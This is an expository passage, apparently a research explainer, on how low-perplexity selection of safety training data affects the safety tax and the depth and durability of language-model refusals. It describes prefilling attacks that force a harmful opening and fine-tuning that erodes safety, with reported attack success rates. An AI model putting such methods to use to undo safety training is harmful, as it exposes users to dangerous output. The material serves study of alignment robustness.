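# Does training on safety data a model already finds likely make its alignment shallow or fragile?

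## Perplexity, forgetting and two ways safety training can be weak

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. Like any further training, it can damage the model's existing abilities. One way to limit the damage is low-perplexity selection, in which developers filter, mask or weight the safety data so that the model trains on text to which it already assigns a high probability. Answers the model wrote itself usually have a high probability too. Training on such data tends to disturb the model's other abilities less, but it may also change the model's behaviour too little, so that safety depends on the opening words of an answer or disappears after the model is trained on something else.

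### How a model assigns probabilities and learns from examples

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

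A model first learns its probabilities from enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on prompts paired with answers that they want it to give. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss is large when the model gave the answer's tokens little probability. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make those tokens more probable.

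Safety training uses the same method on different examples, typically a harmful request followed by a refusal. Many developers add a stage of preference training, in which people mark one of two answers as better and the training favours it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred answer calls this a felony and declines, while the rejected one starts explaining fake expense reports. The loss above does not distinguish safety examples from any others. Training adjusts the model in whatever way makes the refusal's tokens more likely, which may or may not produce a general habit of refusing.

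To check the result, researchers give the model harmful requests and measure the share it answers unsafely, called the attack success rate (ASR). The ASRs in the following two papers are not directly comparable, because the papers use different requests and grade the answers differently. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) uses 330 requests and has GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, counting only the fives as harmful. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages over four other sets of requests and uses a trained classifier to judge the answers.

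### Perplexity

Perplexity condenses the token probabilities of a text into one number. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, the form in which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives it. For an answer to a prompt this is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model, meaning the model before safety training, whose probabilities serve to score the data.

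If the answer "I cannot help." splits into four tokens, counting the full stop, the reference model might assign them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, in order. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.609, −0.693 and −0.223, which add up to −3.219. The average negative log-probability is therefore 0.805, and the perplexity is $e^{0.805}$, or about 2.24. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.24 equally likely tokens at each step.

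If "shan't" replaces "cannot" and has a probability of 0.002, while the other three probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 7.07. A single odd word can make a whole answer look unlikely. For this reason, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses selective token masking, which leaves unlikely tokens out of the loss and trains on the rest.

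The expression inside the exponential is the supervised fine-tuning loss before the first training step, so selecting low-perplexity answers means selecting answers on which the loss is already small. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes figures from models with different tokenizers hard to compare. This problem mostly doesn't affect low-perplexity selection, because it ranks texts under one model.

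### Movement, forgetting and the safety tax

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model opens its reply to some harmful request with "Sure" nine times in ten and with "I", the start of a refusal, once in ten. Safety training reverses the odds. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 1.76 nats. Had the model already begun with "I" six times in ten, reaching the same end point would have taken only 0.23 nats.

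Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula changes the result from 0.23 to 0.31. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) puts the original model first, while Qi and colleagues put the safety-trained model first.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour caused by training on something new. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it by training a model on one task, such as mathematics, and then testing it on unrelated benchmarks, including common sense and coding. They find that the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicts forgetting well. This is a large part of the case for training data that keep the model close to the original.

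The loss of other abilities from safety training is called the safety tax. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Safety Tax* for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained one such model on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with the same short piece of thinking and a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.40% to 32.49%. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a safety tax occurs whenever $J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$ is negative, where $J_r$ is reasoning performance and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more widely, to include losses in conversation, coding and other general abilities, and that wider sense is the useful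 one here.

A model may therefore lose reasoning ability during safety training, and later training on something else may erode its ability to refuse.

### On-policy and off-policy training

Training is on-policy when the text comes from the model as it is being trained, and off-policy when the text was fixed in advance or came from another source. The two objectives that Shenfeld and colleagues compare make the difference visible:

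$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)\right], \qquad L_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

In supervised fine-tuning, on the left, the answers come from an outside source $\pi_\beta$. In reinforcement learning, on the right, the model $\pi$ writes the answers, and $A$ scores each one relative to others for the same prompt, so training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. On-policy training can also be done without rewards. In Shang and colleagues' on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answer, and a teacher model provides the probabilities that the student should move towards at each token.

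Answers that a model wrote before its training began are off-policy under the strict definition, because its weights change as it trains. The distinction between such answers and fully on-policy data may matter less in practice. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) report in *Retaining by Doing* that approximately on-policy data also show promise against forgetting and are much more efficient to produce.

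### Shallow is one weakness, fragile another

Critics often call safety training both shallow and fragile. Qi and colleagues call alignment shallow when safety behaviour depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. A model with shallow alignment opens with "I cannot" and continues harmlessly, but if someone forces it to begin with "Sure, here's a detailed guide", it is likely to supply the guide. Alignment is fragile, or has low durability, when little of the safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning. That fine-tuning may be harmful, with unsafe answers among its examples, or benign, with nothing objectionable in it. Shang and colleagues measure durability by how much the attack success rate (ASR) rises after the later fine-tuning.

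A model can resist a forced harmful opening but not harmful fine-tuning, or the reverse, because the first changes the text the model has to continue and the second changes the model itself. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When the retrained model was forced to start with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.5%, compared with 57.0% for the original model. By that measure its safety was deep, yet fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples raised the ASR to 55.2%.

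Shallow safety can also survive fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original, shallow model on the same 100 harmful examples, but with a loss that kept the probabilities of each answer's first five tokens close to their original values. Its ASR ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the protection came from the fine-tuning procedure, so only someone who controls that procedure can ensure it. Deeper alignment did make safety somewhat more durable (an ASR of 55.2% rather than 88.9%), so the two weaknesses are related, but they still need separate tests.

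### Four properties of training data

Calling training data "close to the model" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean any of four things: that the reference model gives the text high probability, that the text has little variety, that the model wrote it, or that training on it changes the model only a little. These properties often occur together. Wu and colleagues scored solutions to mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B Instruct and found an average perplexity of 2.45 for human solutions, 2.11 for the model's rephrasings of them and 1.34 for solutions the model had written from scratch. But likelihood can vary separately from each of the other three properties.

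Authorship is the easiest factor to separate from perplexity. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4 rewrote personal narratives, and their perplexity under GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, fell from 22.8 to 17.7. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) similarly reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models assigned lower perplexity to answers by GPT-4 and Claude than to human answers. A developer can therefore gather low-perplexity text without having the target model write it.

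Average perplexity does not measure variety, so a thousand copies of one likely refusal can score the same as a thousand different refusals. Wu and colleagues measured variety in a model's answers after training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on programming problems, once on every token and once with the unlikely tokens masked, and sampled four answers to each of 100 mathematics questions. They then scored the overlap between answers, with higher scores for more similar answers. The score rose from 20.5 before fine-tuning to 40.3 with ordinary training and 40.8 with masking. Masking made the training text more likely, but variety fell about as much as it did with ordinary training. Training on narrow data can also damage a model's other abilities. In Huang and colleagues' work, training on uniform refusals halved the model's reasoning accuracy.

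How far training moves a model depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and any penalties on change, as well as on the text. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on human-written programming solutions in several ways. The size of the weight change was 17.75 in one run and 0.54 in another that used strong weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training. Both runs used the same solutions, which therefore had the same perplexity under the reference model.

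### What is being traded

Training on safety data that a model already finds likely helps preserve its abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that safety training harmed reasoning more when the data was further from the target model's own distribution, and that rewriting the data to fit the model recovered much of the loss while keeping the model safe. Whether this also makes the safety training less durable is an open question.

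There is a straightforward argument that training on likely data makes alignment more fragile. Shang and colleagues attribute the fragility of ordinary safety training partly to its modest datasets, which change the weights so little that later updates overwrite the changes. Data chosen to change the model even less should then produce more fragile alignment. However, this assumes that the extra changes caused by unlikely data improve safety. Some may only teach the model unfamiliar wording, which reduces its ability without making it safer. To test this, one could train two copies of a model to the same ASR, one on likely data and one on unlikely data, put both through the same later fine-tuning, and compare the rise in ASR and the safety tax. If the copies start from different levels of safety, the comparison is weak evidence about the choice of data.

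The answer matters most to anyone who publishes a model's weights or sells access to fine-tuning, because other people will keep training the model, usually without meaning to make it unsafe. Shang and colleagues tested a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters that had gone through conventional safety training. Its average ASR rose from 2.58% to 14.16% after one pass through GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A developer who tests only before release sees the lower figure. The safety tax appears in that developer's own benchmark scores, but poor durability appears later, when other people train their copies of the model. A team that picks its safety data by release-day tests would therefore notice that low-perplexity selection reduces the safety tax, but could easily miss that it makes the safety training less durable.

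## What choosing likely answers does to the training target

Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the distribution of its training examples. When developers discard the safety examples that the reference model finds unlikely, they change the distribution that the model learns to match. The statistical method of importance weighting describes this change exactly. Low-perplexity selection keeps a model close to its original state partly because the model avoids learning unfamiliar wording, and perhaps also because it avoids learning to refuse requests that it would otherwise answer.

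### Selection as a weight of zero or one

Suppose a training set comes from a distribution $p$, but the developer cares about the average loss under another distribution $q$. The importance weight of an example $z$ is the ratio of its probabilities under the two, also known as the density ratio. With $\ell(z)$ as the loss on one example,

$$w(z)=\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\left[w(z)\,\ell(z)\right]=\sum_z p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell(z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\ell(z)\right].$$

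The two factors $p(z)$ cancel, so minimising the weighted loss on examples from $p$ amounts to training on $q$.

A safety set might contain 1,000 harmful requests, 900 in English and 100 in other languages, for a model whose users write only half of their harmful requests in English. Each English example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The two groups then contribute equally to the loss, which matches their shares of users' harmful requests.

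Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used weights of this kind to correct for covariate shift, in which inputs are distributed differently in training and in use but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. The exact weights give the right loss on average, but Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, note that they are numerically unstable on small samples. To reduce this instability, Shimodaira raised each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which introduces some bias. With a power of 0.5, the requests in other languages would carry 25% of the total weight, between their 10% share of the data and their 50% share in use.

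A perplexity threshold $\tau$ is also a weight, with only two possible values:

$$w_\tau(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)\le\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad p_\tau(x,y)=\frac{w_\tau(x,y)\,p(x,y)}{Z}.$$

Here $Z$ is the share of examples that pass. Training on those examples makes the target $p_\tau$, a truncated version of the original data distribution. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats data filtering as the special case of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

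In the language example, the weights correct a mismatch between the training set and the requests that users send. The perplexity threshold depends only on the reference model's probabilities, not on what users send. If the full safety set was a fair sample of the requests the model will receive, truncating it creates the kind of mismatch that Shimodaira's weights remove. However, some unlikely examples are garbled text or refusals of harmless questions, and discarding those can bring the training set closer to what the developer wants.

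The damage from the truncation depends on whether it removes only answers or whole prompts. If the dataset has several answers to each prompt, a threshold may keep a likely one for every prompt. If each prompt has only one answer, discarding that answer removes the prompt too.

### Why a zero weight is hard to undo

Unequal weights make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted examples:

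$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size for the 1,000 requests in the language example is 360, because 100 of them carry half the total weight and any oddity among those 100 has a large effect. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the weights' second moment, which is the average of their squares (here 2.78). In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) point out simple cases in which weighting fails, and they prove learning guarantees for unbounded weights provided that the second moment is bounded.

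With weights of 0 and 1, the effective sample size is the number of examples kept, so it is a poor way to detect whether low-perplexity selection has left out types of request. Keeping the 400 likeliest examples out of 1,000 gives the same figure as keeping 400 at random, although the random sample still represents every common type of request and the likeliest 400 may not.

A developer can reverse a small weight. If some kind of request entered the training set at a tenth of its proper rate, multiplying its loss by ten restores the balance, at the price of more noise. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give the general correction. Let $s=1$ mean that an example made it into the training set. Each example then needs the weight

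$$w(z)=\frac{\Pr[s=1]}{\Pr[s=1\mid z]},$$

and the correction is exact provided that every example had some chance of selection. For an example that the threshold always excludes, the denominator is zero, and the training set contains nothing for the weight to multiply.

This failure is easy to miss because the correction requires selection probabilities only for examples in the training set. A developer can compute every weight without an error and still get an average over the wrong distribution. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri relate their condition to the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between distributions, which is infinite in this case. To fill the gap, the developer has to go back to the discarded examples or collect new ones.

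### The least a model must move to be safe

Safety training has to change a model somewhere, and it is possible to calculate the smallest change that would do. Take a prompt $x$, and let $S$ be the set of safe answers to it. The reference model $\pi_0$ answers safely with probability

$$\alpha=\sum_{y\in S}\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

which is P(safe) for that prompt. Let $\pi_0^+$ be the reference model conditioned on safety. It gives unsafe answers a probability of zero and divides the probability of each safe answer by $\alpha$, so that the total is 1 again. Every safe answer therefore satisfies $\pi_0(y\mid x)=\alpha\,\pi_0^+(y\mid x)$.

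Now let $r$ be any distribution that produces only safe answers. Its KL divergence from the reference model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y\in S}r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,\pi_0^+(y\mid x)}=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_0^+).$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $r$ and $\pi_0^+$ are identical. A model that is always safe on a prompt therefore has a KL divergence of at least $-\log P(\text{safe})$ nats from the reference model, and only the conditioned reference model achieves that minimum. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove this in *THINKSAFE* and use it to argue for training a model on safe answers it has written itself.

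The two terms correspond to the two savings in the opening paragraph. $-\log\alpha$ measures how much the model must change to become safe, and no choice of wording can reduce it. The other term measures how much more the model must change to be safe in a way that differs from its own, for instance by copying another model's phrases. Choosing likelier answers to the same prompt can reduce this other term without making the model less safe. Discarding the prompt removes both terms, but then the model gets no training on that prompt.

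Low perplexity does not by itself make the extra cost small. The same divergence also equals

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\left[-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\right]-H(r),$$

where $H(r)$ is the entropy of $r$, a measure of how varied its answers are. Likelier answers shrink the first term, but less variety shrinks the entropy, which pushes the divergence back up. Consider a stock refusal of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1.3. Each token is very likely, yet the reference model gives the whole sentence a probability of only 0.005. A model that always answered with that sentence would be 5.25 nats from the reference model, even on a prompt where the reference model already refused nine times in ten. Refusing in all the ways the reference model does would cost only 0.105. Training rarely drives a model all the way to a single answer, but the calculation shows why uniform refusals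 can move a model a long way despite their low perplexity.

These figures put the safety-trained model first in the KL divergence. In the other order, which Shenfeld and colleagues use, the divergence is infinite for a perfectly safe model, because it gives zero probability to answers that the original model sometimes produced. For a model that still answers unsafely 1% of the time, the minimum divergence is 0.14 nats on a prompt where the original model's P(safe) was 0.9 and 4.18 nats where it was 0.05. In either order, making the model safe requires a much larger divergence on prompts that the original model usually answers unsafely.

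On harmless prompts, by contrast, conditioning on safety barely changes the target. Suppose 98% of the reference model's answers to such a prompt pass a safety filter. Lee and colleagues show that if the target keeps only those answers, its expected score on any measure from 0 to 1, such as the share of correct answers, differs from the reference model's by at most 0.02. The bound applies to the target distribution, and imperfect training can add further errors.

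### What selection saves and what it leaves unsafe

Selection can reduce the KL divergence while leaving most unsafe answers in place. Suppose 80% of harmful prompts are easy, meaning the reference model already answers them safely with probability 0.9. The other 20% are hard, and it answers them safely with probability only 0.05. Before any safety training, the model answers 27% of harmful prompts unsafely, with 8 percentage points coming from easy prompts and 19 from hard ones.

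Making the model safe on an easy prompt requires changing its answer distribution by at least $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105 nats. A hard prompt requires a change of at least $-\log 0.05$, or 3.00 nats. The average minimum change over all prompts is 0.68 nats, and hard prompts account for 88% of it. If selection leaves only easy prompts in the training set, and what the model learns from them does not transfer to hard ones, the average falls to 0.08 nats and 19% of answers are still unsafe.

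| Training | Minimum average KL (nats) | Unsafe answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 27% |
| Easy prompts only, no transfer | 0.08 | 19% |
| Easy prompts only, P(safe) on hard prompts rises to 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| All prompts | 0.68 | 0% |

Each nat of change in the model on easy prompts removes three times as many unsafe answers as a nat on hard prompts, so a developer who judges data by the reduction in ASR per nat will favour the truncated data. The truncated data would also look nearly as good as the full data on a test set of mostly easy prompts.

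The table's third row allows for transfer. Refusing one kind of request may well make a model refuse others, and then the loss of hard prompts matters less. But transfer has a cost too. Raising P(safe) on a prompt from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ moves the model by at least

$$\beta\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

nats, regardless of which examples produced the change. Going from 0.05 to 0.5 takes at least 0.83 nats on each hard prompt. If training on easy prompts makes the model safer on hard ones, its distribution on the hard ones must have moved, and part of the apparent saving disappears.

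The example also assumes that selection removes exactly the hard prompts. How closely a perplexity threshold does this depends on the length of the answers. Suppose that the first token decides between refusing and complying, and that each later token of a refusal contributes 0.3 nats to the loss. A five-token refusal then has a perplexity of 1.30 on an easy prompt and 2.31 on a hard one, so a threshold of 2 would separate them. For a 50-token refusal, the perplexities are 1.34 and 1.42, and ordinary differences in wording could easily exceed this gap. Low-perplexity selection is therefore more likely to remove hard prompts when the refusals are short. Selective token masking, which drops individual unlikely tokens, can remove the decisive first token regardless of the answer's length.

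### Softer weights

Instead of discarding unlikely text, developers can give it a small weight. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) does this for each token. Its inventors, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by rewriting the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning as an average over answers sampled from the model itself:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

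Here $y^*$ is the answer in the training set, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 when the model happens to produce exactly that answer and 0 otherwise. In the language of reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward only for reproducing the training answer, and an importance weight of $1/\pi$ multiplies the reward. For an answer with a probability of 0.001, the weight is 1,000. Wu, Zhou and colleagues blame these very large weights for unstable training and poor generalisation. DFT cancels them by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability:

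$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\left[\pi(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\right]\log\pi(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a factor that training treats as a constant.

Ordinary fine-tuning raises a training token's softmax score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the model learns most from unlikely tokens. DFT changes a single line of code to make the increase proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the model learns most from tokens with probability near 1/2.

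| Probability of the training token | Push in ordinary fine-tuning | Push in DFT |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe the same effect in terms of targets. They show that giving a token a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 amounts to training towards a mixture of the observed token, with share $w$, and the model's current distribution, with share $1-w$. When $w$ is 0, the target is the current distribution, so the model learns nothing from that token. If a refusal opens with a token of probability 0.05, ordinary fine-tuning sets a target of 1 for it, while DFT, with $w = 0.05$, sets a target of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10.

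That target rises as the token becomes more likely, so DFT can eventually teach an unlikely refusal, but it may take too long. In a toy model with two possible next tokens and a constant, small learning rate, raising the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.05 to 0.5 takes about six times as many steps with DFT as with ordinary fine-tuning. When the probability starts at 0.002, DFT takes about 71 times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning. In a short training run, a very small weight can therefore have almost the same effect as a weight of zero.

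DFT often works well in mathematics. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 15.92% to 31.58% with DFT, but only to 18.01% with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does better, however. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical reasoning, the model scored 38.60% with probability weighting and 47.41% with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored higher in mathematics for one combination of model and dataset, at 40.55% compared with 32.20% for probability weighting.

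Xie and colleagues suggest that a token can be unlikely for two reasons. The training answer may be one of many acceptable answers, so there is little point in forcing the model to copy it. Or the model may lack the knowledge that the example is supposed to teach. Probability weighting treats both cases alike. Their method keeps the weight but replaces the model's current distribution in the mixture with one shifted towards a teacher model's, so the model still gets some correction on unlikely tokens. On the medical task with Llama-3.1-8B, this method reached 47.73%.

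Favouring likely tokens does not necessarily keep a model close to its starting point either. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the KL divergence from the base model during medical training and found that DFT made the model drift far from it. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which examples that are already likely get large weights and training makes them likelier still. The weight then concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, which lowers the effective sample size. With 10,000 medical examples, DFT lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 31.38% to 29.19%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.37%. With 100,000 examples, DFT did better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the problem may be most serious when data are scarce, as they often are in safety training.

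Their remedy, anchored supervised fine-tuning, adds a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$L_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=L_{\mathrm{DFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\right],$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $\lambda$, set to 0.05, controls the strength of the penalty. On the 10,000 medical examples this brought accuracy to 42.03%. Adding the KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 30.95%, so the gain came from the combination. For anyone who chooses likely data in order to limit forgetting, the comparison is a reason to measure KL divergence directly and not to infer it from the perplexity of the data.

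An anchor does nothing to restore the hard prompts' share of the loss. In the example with easy and hard prompts, suppose each of 1,000 training examples is weighted by the reference model's P(safe). Hard prompts then make up 1.4% of the total weight, down from 20%, yet the effective sample size still looks adequate at 822.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to token weighting. A non-negative weight can strengthen or weaken the push towards a training token but cannot reverse it. They propose completing ordinary fine-tuning first, freezing the result, and then learning how strongly to apply each part of the change, with negative values allowed. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method scored 37.84% in mathematics, about five points more than DFT.

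When a model confidently prefers a different token from the one in the training data, the data may be wrong, so some weighting methods deliberately give such tokens less weight. In safety training, however, these conflicts often arise when a refusal is paired with a harmful request that the model is almost certain to comply with, and the example is meant to correct that confidence. The experiments with these methods cover mathematics, medicine and programming, so they offer little evidence about how much such weighting would weaken safety.

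### Do weights fade during training?

An older study suggests that small weights might do little harm. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained neural networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared, and networks trained with very different weights mostly gave the same answers.

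Weighting training examples matters when a model can't classify them all correctly, because the weights determine which errors count most. A large network can classify every training example correctly, which leaves no errors for the weights to prioritize. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved a version of this for linear classifiers in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there. If no boundary separates them perfectly, the weights help determine the final solution.

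Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training and to very wide neural networks trained to predict a number. They also found that regularisation, a penalty on changes to the network, preserves the weights' influence only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

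If the same held for safety training, a developer could give unlikely refusals a small weight and the model would learn them anyway. But typical fine-tuning runs are probably far too short for this. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on recognising paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes to settle. Training runs for the newer methods are similarly short, with Xie and colleagues using one pass and Lee and colleagues three. In Xu, Ye and Ruan's analysis, the influence of the weights shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

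Language also differs from sorting pictures into two classes because a sentence can have many acceptable continuations. If a dataset contains two different answers to the same prompt, no model can give both a probability of 1. It has to split probability between them, and the weights continue to influence the split. A small safety set with one fixed refusal per request is more like sorting pictures of cats and dogs, since a model can memorise all of it. Many passes over such a set could make the effect of the weights fade, though the model's answers would probably become narrower.

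These results don't cover examples that the developer has removed, because the proofs require weights that stay above zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan set a positive lower bound on the weights, and Zhai and colleagues assume that each weight approaches a positive limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, deleting part of one class from the training set lastingly shifted the networks' predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Keeping one hard prompt in ten therefore has a different effect from giving all hard prompts a weight of 0.1, although the average loss is the same at the start. With enough passes, a model can still learn from every down-weighted prompt, but it learns to handle the deleted ones only if what it learns from the rest transfers.

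## Why likely training data cause less forgetting

Each training step reduces the difference between a model's predictions and the training text. When the model already finds the text likely, that difference is small, so the model changes little and tends to keep its other abilities. Experiments in mathematics, programming and image tasks mostly support this explanation. However, training on ordinary data with a lower learning rate prevents much of the same forgetting. Limiting forgetting also preserves the model's earlier behavior, which can include answering harmful requests.

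### How strongly a token pushes the model

The loss on a training token $y$ is $-\log\pi(y)$. Because softmax computes the probabilities, this equals $-z_y+\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$, where $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$. Differentiating with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=\pi(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y].$$

The gradient for each token's score is its predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the training token and 0 for every other token. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, "all" had a probability of 0.44. If the training text continues with "all", a training step pushes that word's score up in proportion to 0.56 and the other three scores down in proportion to their own probabilities. If the text continues with "that", which had a probability of 0.08, the step pushes the score for "that" up in proportion to 0.92 and the score for "all" down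 in proportion to 0.44. If the training token has a probability of 0.99, no push is larger than 0.01.

Training can change the scores only by changing the weights. It computes the gradient for the weights by multiplying these pushes by a matrix that describes how each score depends on each weight, so small pushes usually produce a small gradient.

An answer's perplexity limits how hard training pushes up its tokens on average. Since $1-p$ is never greater than $-\log p$, the average of $1-p$ over the answer's tokens is at most the logarithm of its perplexity. For an answer with a perplexity of 1.16, the average push is therefore at most 0.15. For a perplexity of 4.83, the logarithm is greater than 1, so it adds no limit, because $1-p$ can't exceed 1 anyway.

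Text that the model wrote itself has a further advantage. If $y$ is a random draw from the model's own distribution, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\pi(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y]\right]=\pi(v)-\pi(v)=0.$$

When a model trains on its own answers, each token still changes the model, but over a large sample these changes cancel out. What the model learns therefore comes from how the answers are filtered, for instance by keeping only the correct or safe ones. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, because a fixed set of answers stops matching the model as it changes. Repeated passes over a small set also teach the model those particular answers.

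Small gradients can still produce large changes in a model's weights. Many developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If every gradient were ten times smaller, the steps would be almost the same size. The total change therefore depends less on gradient size than on the learning rate and on whether successive gradients point in the same direction.

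### Masking the unlikely tokens

Wu and colleagues tested whether likelihood itself protects a model's abilities. They used selective token masking, in which the reference model scores every token of the training answers once before training. The loss then excludes tokens with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so this removes tokens with a probability below 0.4, which make up roughly 20–24% of all tokens.

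They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, using four versions of the answers. For the version in the model's own words, they sampled up to 32 solutions to each problem, kept those that passed the tests and trained on the most likely one. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on MBPP and the average relative change on four other benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science questions and database queries.

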